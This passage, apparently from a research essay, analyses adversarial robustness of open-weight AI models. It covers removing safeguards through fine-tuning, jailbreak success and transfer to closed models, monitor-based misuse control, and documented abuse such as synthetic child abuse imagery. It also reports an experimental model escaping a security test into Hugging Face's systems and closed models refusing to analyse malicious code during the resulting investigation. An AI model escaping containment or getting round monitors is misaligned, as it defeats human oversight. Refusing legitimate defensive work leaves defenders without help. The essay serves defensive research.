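# Priorities for adversarial robustness research on openly released model weights

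## What changes once a model's weights can be downloaded?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. Developers usually publish the weights on Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models. The developer of a closed-weight model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, keeps the weights private, and users reach the model only through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other programs send it requests). Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, including GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen, and that some need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device.

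A model is adversarially robust to the extent that it behaves as intended when someone tries to make it misbehave. Researchers developed the idea for attackers who can only choose a model's inputs. An attacker who can download the weights also has the model itself, and that changes which defences are worth having.

### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it computes with. A language model cuts text into short pieces, runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions with its weights, and produces a probability for every possible next piece. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that those probabilities fit real text better. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the long and expensive first stage, which uses trillions of pieces of text. Fine-tuning continues the same process on a much smaller set of examples,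 usually to change how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can fine-tune the model.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. The most common safeguard inside the model is refusal training, which is fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It changes the model's responses but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. Developers who don't want the model to have that knowledge can use data filtering, which keeps dangerous material out of the training data, or unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a capability from a finished model.

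A filter is a program separate from the weights, often a small model itself, that reads the user's request or the draft answer and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Closed systems rely on filters for much of their protection. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, writes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that a holder (a person who has a copy of the weights and can change them) can trivially disable an external safeguard but cannot easily detach one built into the model.

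An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can't rebuild the model from scratch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. This matters for robustness because only the developer can filter the training data, although outsiders can alter the finished model as they like.

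### From altered photographs to altered weights

Research on adversarial robustness began with image classifiers. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a neural network mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published what became the field's standard illustration, a picture of a panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon with over 99% confidence after they added faint noise.

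Let f be an image classifier with weights θ, and let x be an image with the correct label y. The attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than some small limit ε, such that f(x + δ; θ) ≠ y. The classifier is robust at x if no such δ exists. Neither the attacker nor the defender changes θ during the attack.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. It still leaves the weights fixed, but because the input is text, the limit ε no longer applies, and the prompt can be as long and odd as the attacker likes. Researchers therefore usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden output.

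Anyone who holds the weights, θ, can change them. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer), by fine-tuning or otherwise, in a way that can weaken its safeguards. Only the holder's resources limit the size of the change. The holder wants altered weights, θ′, with which the model does the blocked task well enough to be useful. The removal cost is the least the holder needs, in training steps, data, money or effort, to get from θ to such a θ′. Tamper resistance is how much tampering a safeguard withstands, measured in the same units.

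In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey of sixteen such problems, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so practical defences can at best make removing them laborious. A model can therefore have an attack success rate of zero against prompts and still have safeguards that take almost no effort to remove.

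### What a developer gives up at release

Most of a closed developer's controls depend on every request passing through its own servers. It can filter requests and answers, watch for patterns of misuse, ask customers who they are and close accounts. Casper and colleagues describe what happens to these controls after an open release. The developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but whoever holds the weights need not run it. Without a central point of access, the developer cannot monitor users or ban them. It also cannot track where copies go or what people do with them, which makes it harder to tell whether the release did harm.

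Once a model's weights can be downloaded, its developer also loses the ability to repair every copy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. That August the company released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which by Casper and colleagues' count was drawing over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If someone had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but existing copies would have kept working, and anyone who preferred the faulty version could have kept it or shared it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes such repair options as "lost permanently".

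After release, a developer can still take down the official download, which slows the spread, or make a dangerous model obsolete sooner by offering a better and safer one. AISI recommends both. The developer can also write prohibitions into the licence, though these are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes despite terms that explicitly prohibited it. Another option is to do more work before release, when the developer can still decide to withhold the weights. This is the purpose of the malicious fine-tuning test, in which a developer trains its own model to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst case.

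The distinction between open and closed models is not absolute, because some closed developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API. Casper and colleagues note that several of the published demonstrations of tampering used this kind of access. But the developer of a closed model can still inspect the training data or shut off the service.

### Four threat models

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what access and budget they have, and what they want to achieve. Four threat models matter for open weights, and a defence that is very useful under one can be almost useless under another.

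The malicious holder downloads the model to do harm with it. This holder may be a hobbyist with one graphics card or a state agency with a data centre, and can work in private and try again as often as the budget allows. Filters and usage policies do not constrain such a holder. Only safeguards in the weights offer any protection, and how much they offer depends on how hard they are to remove.

An outsider may also attack an honest deployer, such as a company that builds a customer-service assistant on an open-weight model and keeps its safeguards running. The attacker can send messages, or plant text where the assistant will read it, but has no direct access to the company's copy of the model. This resembles an attack on a closed model, except that the attacker has the large advantage of being able to download an identical model and practise on it. Jailbreak resistance and filters are both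 useful here. AISI argues similarly that filters are worth releasing with a model, even though anyone who holds the weights can switch them off, because they protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and give downstream developers something to build into products.

A saboteur in the supply chain targets people who download models in good faith. Open-weight models often pass through a series of parties who each modify and republish them, sometimes across several jurisdictions. Casper and colleagues argue that such chains give a single actor more chances to insert harmful behaviour, including a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input triggers it. The chains also make it harder to work out who was responsible.

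In the last case, an honest holder of the weights fine-tunes the model for an ordinary purpose and accidentally weakens its safeguards. Özcan and colleagues report that small, seemingly harmless changes can do this, and that standard evaluations often fail to detect the damage. A safeguard that could withstand a determined attacker would presumably withstand this too, but withstanding accidental damage does not ensure that it would withstand an attack. Protecting careful users from accidents is a much easier goal.

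### What openness is good for

Open weights also have several benefits, which the people most worried about the risks tend to acknowledge. A hospital or a bank can run an open model on its own machines without sending data to the provider. AISI adds that users can adapt such a model to a particular task and build on it without the risk that a provider will alter or discontinue it. It also says that some safety research, including some of its own, requires the weights. Independent researchers were able to study DeepSeek-R1, a model near the frontier at its release, because its developer had published the weights.

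Low cost is a large part of the appeal of open models. In AISI's tests, one long simulated cyberattack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro was also clearly weaker on that test. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, gives examples where no commercial service would have been suitable. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them, and East African farmers run a crop-disease model on a phone with no signal. There is little firm evidence on the wider economic benefit, which Özcan and colleagues had to infer from studies of open science and open-source software.

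Safeguards on closed models also hinder defensive work. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall recounts how an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test in the summer of 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

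The political argument is about who controls the technology. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies, and doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable capabilities. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, goes further and presents open weights as the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. That claim seems too strong, but the concern about concentrated power does not depend on it.

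### How far open models trail closed ones

How much an unguarded open model matters depends on what it can do. The most recent general measure puts the leading open model about three months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched each major open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 337 against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had matched Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

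A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next strong open release cuts it. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November and has been growing since. An average is steadier, and the research group Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026.

Estimates of the lag are somewhat longer for offensive cyber skills, where much of the present worry lies. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October) found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had measured its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at four months behind on 70 short tasks and just under seven months behind on a simulated attack against a corporate network. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. Through most of 2025, AISI's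 estimate had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's testing body, instead found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber than overall. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model in cyber to a closed model from four months earlier, and overall to one from six months earlier. The choice of tests could probably produce a difference of two months in either direction.

The true gap may be larger. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. *How far behind are open models*, an undated LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose contents are secret. One would expect this difference if developers had tuned open models to the public tests. However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since its testers made no special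 effort to get the best performance out of them.

Individual abilities can reach open models sooner than a wide gap between open and closed models would suggest. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks end to end on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. Five months later, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported strong abilities of the same kind in Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in this finding, though its researchers also acknowledge that defenders can use the model.

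The lag matters to the choice of defences because of marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, a closed developer had already been selling access to a model of similar general ability for two months, with controls on its use. The release made that level of ability available without the controls. Another open model of equal strength would add much less risk, because anyone looking for an unguarded model could already download Kimi, and a costly safeguard on the new model would prevent little harm. The case for making safeguards hard to remove is therefore strongest for whichever model is about to become the most capable open one.

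## What harm from modified open models has been observed?

The clearest documented harm from modified open models is synthetic child sexual abuse imagery, which offenders make with altered image and video models. Thousands of altered language models are also available, but the evidence about them is mostly counts and test results. The most serious concerns about them, such as help with biological weapons, are still forecasts.

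### Child sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, can legally view and assess child sexual abuse material, which very few researchers can do. According to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), its analysts judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 to be realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The analysts put 65% of the AI videos in category A, the most extreme class in UK law, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they saw that year. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI images for which the analysts recorded the child's sex.

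The IWF calls open models the "tool of choice" for making this material because they run on the offender's own computer, accept any prompt and have no meaningful moderation. Its analysts have seen members of dark-web forums warn each other against using cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, fearing that a provider could keep records and identify them. Some forums ban people who try to use these services. This is unusually direct evidence that some offenders prefer open models because the developer cannot monitor their use.

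This evidence comes from offenders who discuss their methods on dark web forums, so it may miss people who use commercial "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. It also doesn't show what share of the 8,029 items came from open models. Casper and colleagues likewise describe modified open image models as the most common tools for making such material, but they rely partly on earlier IWF work, so their account is not fully independent confirmation.

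Offenders also trade the altered models themselves. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 custom models, some of which offenders had trained to reproduce the likenesses of known abuse victims, child actors and young athletes. One victim, whom the IWF calls Olivia, was abused between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties. Offenders trained models on images of that abuse and gave the models away. Such models are usually small add-ons to a standard open model. They are cheap to make on a home computer and easy to share, and nobody can recall them.

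### How fast the imagery is spreading

The growth rate depends heavily on whether one counts individual images and videos or reports. The total number of AI-generated child sexual abuse images and videos rose by 14% in 2025, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of reports containing such material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to IWF figures published in The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The two rates can differ because one report can contain a single image or hundreds.

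A 14% rise in 2025 implies roughly 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. Still images must therefore have fallen by about a third in 2025, while videos rose sharply. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the IWF found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. That is nearly three times the 2025 monthly rate, but the comparison probably exaggerates the longer trend because 2025 seems to have been a low year for still images.

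The rise in videos from 13 to 3,443 is harder to dismiss. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that the total depends on where analysts look and what the public reports. It also notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025. A change in where analysts looked could explain a doubling, but it is unlikely to explain an increase this large. The most likely explanation is that offenders started using the new models soon after developers released them.

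All these counts miss material on private devices and encrypted networks, and they may miss more as the models improve. Analysts label an image as AI-generated if, for example, it contains obvious mistakes or the victim says it is fake, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). Better models make fewer mistakes, so more of their output will pass for photographs.

AI material is still a small part of the problem. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), so the 491 with realistic AI material were about one in 640. This share understates the harm to people like Olivia, because each new image extends the original abuse.

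Children are also reporting suspected fakes of themselves to Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down. It received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. But these include images made with ordinary editing software, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Moon (2026), in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, reports that researchers found models on Hugging Face that would generate sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent. That finding does not measure how many people have been harmed.

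### Language models with their safeguards removed

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). In a November 2025 talk, Casper put the number at about 7,000, based on a search for two such labels (Casper, 2025, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*). NCITE, an American counterterrorism research centre, counted over 6,000 models altered by one technique, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Puresource News. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which describes itself as the first large-scale analysis of such models, examined 8,608 repositories on the site.

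These figures don't form a series. The July 2026 count is lower than the November 2025 count almost certainly because the search terms differed. The tenfold rise that NCITE reported is better evidence of growth, assuming the centre counted the same way both times. Even so, anyone can upload a model under any label, and many repositories hold only a compressed copy of a model already uploaded. The label doesn't show that the removal worked, or that the altered model is still good at anything.

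Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker observes that someone who removes a model's safeguards has not necessarily designed it for any of those purposes. The policy depends on the uploader's intent, which the company has to infer largely from the description. It could prohibit one upload and allow another with nearly identical weights because the first uploader advertised a tool for attacks and the second a model that answers everything.

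In early October 2026 the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber operations. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed that model and not others. In November the same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 without safeguards to anyone who accepted certain conditions, and claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Others were offering versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 expressly for offensive security. The creators of one said that in tests it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, programs that secretly record what a victim types. Since similarly marketed models stayed up, the wording of the description can't fully explain the removal.

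The uploader whose model the company removed was also advertising an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 by 11 November, a week after Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The altered version may not perform as advertised, but its early appearance undermines any plan that relies on a long delay between a release and the first copy without safeguards.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from handing the result to everyone. Once one skilled person has removed the safeguards and uploaded the altered model, everyone else only has to download it. A safeguard that is too difficult for most users to remove will therefore not stop them for long if one capable person is willing to publish an altered version.

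### What is known about crimes

Stokel-Walker's evidence is about the availability of modified models and tests of them, not crimes committed with them. After Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's safeguards, it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests, but that result shows only what the model would do for a criminal. Casper and colleagues mention security research that identified open models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. The people who made those models presumably meant harm, but the models' existence doesn't show how anyone used them.

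At least one documented attack involved an open-weight language model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that malware targeting government bodies used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands to run on infected computers. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian state hacking group APT28. However, the malware accessed the model through an online service, and the attackers apparently did not need to alter the weights. The requests resembled routine system administration, so a model would be unlikely to refuse them, and safeguards that were harder to remove would probably have made no difference.

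Known cases probably understate criminal use of altered text models. The developer of a closed model can search its records for misuse and publish what it finds. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that someone had used Claude, a closed model, in ways that could support work on biological weapons. A person who does the same with an open model offline leaves no records with its developer. Investigators would have to seize the computer or find traces of the model in the attack.

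Documented harm is concentrated in images partly because harm from images is easiest to document. An abuse image is itself illegal, it circulates, and a trained analyst can sometimes recognise it as synthetic. A phishing email from a modified language model looks like any other phishing email, and advice that someone reads and acts on may leave no trace.

The number of altered models is also a poor guide to harm because many people want them for lawful reasons. 何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that the developer of a popular tool for removing safeguards says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. However, the developer has an obvious interest in saying so, and the report gives no usage figures. Woodward worries about mass distribution but accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Even ordinary safeguards can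 hinder defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that they did so when Hugging Face investigated the attack on its own systems using the American models it tried first.

Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, still thinks the benefits are too small to justify the risk, according to 何. Andrew Arditi, who helped discover how a small part of a model's internals controls refusal, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn". Arditi would like researchers to look for ways to customise a model without removing all its safeguards. The weight to give either view depends on who downloads these models and why. Download counts can't settle that, because they include automated and repeated downloads and omit copies that people pass on elsewhere.

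### Should the research follow the documented harm?

Most research on making safeguards hard to remove concerns text models. In the November 2025 talk, Casper said that sexual deepfakes, including those of children, were becoming one of the first areas where AI does truly widespread and devastating harm, but the talk's main experimental result came from keeping biological knowledge out of a language model. The survey by Casper and colleagues lists extending data filtering to other modalities, such as images, as an open problem.

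One reason for the mismatch is probably legal. UK law prohibits generating child sexual abuse material by any method, so a researcher can't test an image model's safeguards by attacking them and examining the output. The IWF says the British government is introducing powers for designated bodies, including the IWF, to test models. Without such an arrangement, researchers have to use substitutes, such as legal adult content, and hope the results carry over.

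The technical problem also differs, so methods that work on language models may not work on image models. Someone who removes a language model's refusals usually wants knowledge that the model already has. Offenders who train an image model on pictures of a particular child are adding something new, which the developer could not have removed by unlearning. Keeping abuse imagery out of the original training data isn't enough either because, as the IWF explains, a model can combine concepts that it learned separately. A developer might have to leave out all sexual content, which is a much larger sacrifice, and then show that the model resists learning it later.

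Another objection, the marginal-risk argument, is that a safeguard on the next open image model would prevent little because capable ones are already widely available. This seems largely right for still images, but it is much weaker for video, where the IWF's count rose sharply in the same year that open models spread. The IWF expects offenders to benefit further as open models catch up with commercial ones. Because of the record on video, this forecast has more support than most forecasts about misuse. Research on images should therefore concentrate on models that would give offenders a new ability, and on building safeguards into them before release.

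Governments and platforms can also act without any advance in robustness. The UK has made it illegal to adapt or distribute models designed to generate abuse imagery (bdnews24.com, *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). When the IWF published its report in March, the EU was still negotiating a similar ban and the US had no federal law that explicitly covered such models. Such bans give hosts a reason to remove the models but do little about copies on private machines.

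Work on text models is still reasonable. A mass-casualty attack might happen once or never, and it would be absurd to wait for one before preparing. But the case for that work rests on estimates of what a future model could let someone do, and its advocates should say so. The existence of 6,500 altered models adds little to that case. People are already being harmed with image and video models, so the case for studying those models doesn't depend on forecasts, and the amount of published work on them looks too small given the evidence.

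## Do jailbreak prompts matter when the attacker holds the weights?

An attacker who has a model's weights can modify the model, which is often easier than finding a jailbreak prompt that works. Making an open-weight model harder to jailbreak may therefore do very little to stop that attacker.

### The redundancy argument

An attacker who holds the weights and wants harmful help can jailbreak the model, tamper with it until it stops refusing, or download a copy that someone else has already altered. The attacker will presumably choose the easiest option. Making the model more resistant to jailbreak prompts therefore makes the attacker's task harder only if jailbreaking was the easiest option.

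An attacker who holds the weights can find a jailbreak that works, remove the model's safeguards, or find a copy that has already been altered, and will choose whichever takes the least effort. If finding an altered copy takes an hour and finding a jailbreak takes a day, a defence that increases the jailbreak time to a month makes no difference to this attacker.

Current open models fit the argument well because all three costs are low. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen et al., 2025) studies attacks that fine-tune a model to comply. It advises companies and policymakers to treat releasing any model that users can fine-tune as also releasing its "evil twin", which is just as capable and will help with anything.

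Prompt resistance adds little to an open model's protection now, but it would be a necessary part of any safeguard that was hard to remove. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examined models that two published defences had hardened against fine-tuning. Two kinds of attack still produced harmful answers without any training. One changed the model's internal activations, which is a form of tampering, but the other only manipulated the text that the model was continuing, which is much closer to a jailbreak. A developer who made fine-tuning difficult would also have to fix weaknesses of this second kind, or attackers would use them instead.

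A model's weakness to jailbreak prompts may be related to its weakness to fine-tuning attacks. Murphy and colleagues found that the jailbreaks that worked best as prompts also tended to make the most damaging fine-tuning attacks. They suggest that developers could use prompt tests, which take little compute, to identify which fine-tuning attacks to defend against, though they caution that the correlation rests on few data points.

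### Users who never modify a model

One reply to the redundancy argument is that most people use a model without modifying it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, although it still lists highly motivated malicious actors as a concern.

Lack of skill is a weak barrier when altered copies of models are easy to download. For *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) needed versions of four open models that would never refuse, and found one for each on Hugging Face. All four were well-known models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, so there might be fewer altered copies of obscure models, but someone looking for an unguarded model has little reason to need an obscure one.

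A better reason to expect some protection is that some people would act on a harmful answer if the model gave it, but wouldn't look for another copy after a refusal. Ordinary refusal training can stop them, and it takes little enough effort that developers should keep doing it. However, people who won't spend an hour finding another copy probably won't spend a day on an elaborate jailbreak either. This argument therefore supports basic refusals much more than it supports research on resisting sophisticated prompts.

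### Compliance and answer quality

A jailbreak can get an answer out of a model and still leave the attacker with a bad answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, wanted to measure this loss, but it is hard to check whether instructions for a bomb are any good. They instead made models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbroke the models and marked the results. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

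tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Accuracy under the jailbreak counts only the questions that the model answered. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the jailbreak tax is 50%.

Across eight types of attack, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92% and was not clearly related to how often the attack succeeded. The largest losses came from attacks in which a second model rewrote the request. Fine-tuning the refusals away largely preserved accuracy. Murphy and colleagues found much the same on a test of general knowledge, where three of four OpenAI models scored about the same after malicious fine-tuning as before, and the fourth lost some ability.

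This difference matters for estimating danger, because a high attack success rate can exaggerate how much help an attacker would get. But it doesn't weaken the redundancy argument and may strengthen it, since an attacker who holds the weights and wants reliable help would prefer tampering even if a jailbreak took the same effort.

Jailbreaking reduces models' capabilities less as the models improve, at least for answering questions. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. On biology questions, the small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Much of the improvement seems to come from better decoding, since most of these jailbreaks disguise the request in a cipher that weaker models often can't read. The most effective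 attack, which searches automatically for text that gets past the developer's filters, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%.

Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was no lower for larger models, but they compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model. Zhu and colleagues' newer result is the better guide to current models, though they all work at Anthropic, tested only its models, and used harmless questions as a substitute for harmful ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also don't get past Anthropic's current filters.

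Jailbreaking also still reduces performance on harder work. Averaged over the five models, the loss was 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary experiment with a multi-step task, Opus 4.6 lost an average of 40%. Someone who holds the weights of a strong open model and wants facts from it might soon do about as well with a jailbreak as with fine-tuning, but someone who wants it to run a long cyberattack still has good reason to tamper with the weights.

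### When attacks carry over to closed models

An attacker can try thousands of prompts on a downloaded model without anyone noticing, then use the successful ones on a closed model, which researchers call transfer. If transfer worked reliably, weaknesses in these downloadable models would also matter to people who never use open models.

In recent tests, the success rate of jailbreak prompts developed on open models and tried on closed ones varied widely with the target model and the attack method. *TAO-Attack* (2026) optimised a piece of text on the open model Vicuna-7B and added it to harmful requests sent to closed models. It succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, but rates were low on GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of Gemini. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) took prompts that had worked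 on the small open model Qwen3-8B and tried them on OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prompts from an older method, which searches for odd strings of characters, worked 2% to 3% of the time. Prompts from the paper's own method, designed for models that reason before answering, worked 64% of the time on o4-mini and 71% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*JailBound* (2026) compared a wider range of targets. Attacks developed on one Qwen model also worked on other open models, with success rates such as 24% on one version of Llama and 56.5% on a larger Qwen. The rates were lowest on closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with Gemini in between. The researchers suspect that the prompts most finely tuned to the original Qwen model may transfer worse because they exploit its peculiarities.

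Transfer therefore seems to depend heavily on how well the closed developer has defended its model, and those defences differ widely. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading closed models in July against combinations of publicly known techniques. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Their random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. When experts chose the combinations, the totals rose to 385 and 231. Neither method found any for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the tests left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, so the results don't show that either model is secure.

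Practising on an open model gives an attacker little advantage against very weak or very strong defences. An attacker who can break Grok for $58 hardly needs the practice. Against the strongest defences, the automated attack that Zhu and colleagues tested got 92% to 100% of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's filters by searching against the filters directly, without an open model. Transferring attacks from an open model probably helps most against closed models with moderate defences, or when the developer bans people who experiment.

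Even where jailbreaks transfer from open models to closed ones, hardening a new open model would not protect closed models, because attackers can still develop their jailbreaks on older open models. Open developers therefore have very little reason to resist jailbreaks for the sake of closed models. The evidence on transfer does give closed developers a reason to test their models against attacks developed on open ones.

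### What outsiders can study

Open models also let outside researchers study robustness in detail. Nikolić and colleagues could fine-tune Llama to refuse mathematics, undo the refusals and compare the result with the original. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, they had to reword mathematical questions in terms of bombs and drugs to trigger its existing refusals. They asked developers to give researchers access to versions without refusals. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic had such a version of Opus 4.6.

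This seems the best reason to keep studying jailbreaks of open models, because what researchers learn can be useful even if the model they studied becomes no safer. But attacks transfer unevenly, and if a prompt that works on Qwen often fails on Claude, a defence that works on Qwen might also fail there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that malicious actors may be able to use open models to find flaws in similar closed ones.

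### The 2023 debate about catastrophic misuse

In 2023 Aidan O'Gara argued that adversarial robustness research could help prevent catastrophes. Future models might be able to guide someone through making a biological weapon. Developers would train them to refuse, but jailbreaks would defeat the refusals, and ten years of robustness research had made only slow progress. O'Gara therefore wanted the field to put more effort and money into the problem.

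The case rested on O'Gara's stated assumptions that closed models would be more dangerous than open ones and that malicious people would be able to use the closed models. O'Gara accepted that robustness to prompts does not stop anyone from fine-tuning an open model, so the argument was not meant to show that jailbreak resistance would protect open weights.

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* replied that a company serving a model can manage this risk even if every individual model can be jailbroken. The company could check the identity of customers who want advanced help with biology, use several AI monitors to score each request, and have experts read the most suspicious ones. It would ban anyone it caught and report them to the police. The plan assumes that making a weapon would take at least hundreds of requests, of which the company has to recognise only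 one.

If the monitors catch each dangerous request with probability p, the chance of catching someone who makes n of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In Redwood's example, p is only 5% and n is 100, so the chance is 99.4%.

That figure is probably too optimistic, because it treats every request as a separate chance of detection. An attacker who had found wording that the monitors consistently miss could make all 100 requests unnoticed. Redwood argues that bans would prevent attackers from finding such wording by trial and error. But attackers could practise on an imitation of the system built from open models, as Redwood recommends the company's own testers do. Even if the 99.4% is right, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of 200 independent attackers would succeed. Redwood proposes that the company strengthen its monitoring or close the service once several investigations are under way.

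The reply is still fairly convincing for closed models, because the company can respond to what it sees. It fails for downloaded weights because nobody monitors the holder's requests, so p is zero and the chance of detection stays at zero however many requests the holder makes. Redwood says its approach doesn't help with open models, and suggests not releasing the weights of models that would make bioweapons much easier to build, at least until defences against such weapons are strong enough.

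### Attackers who combine models

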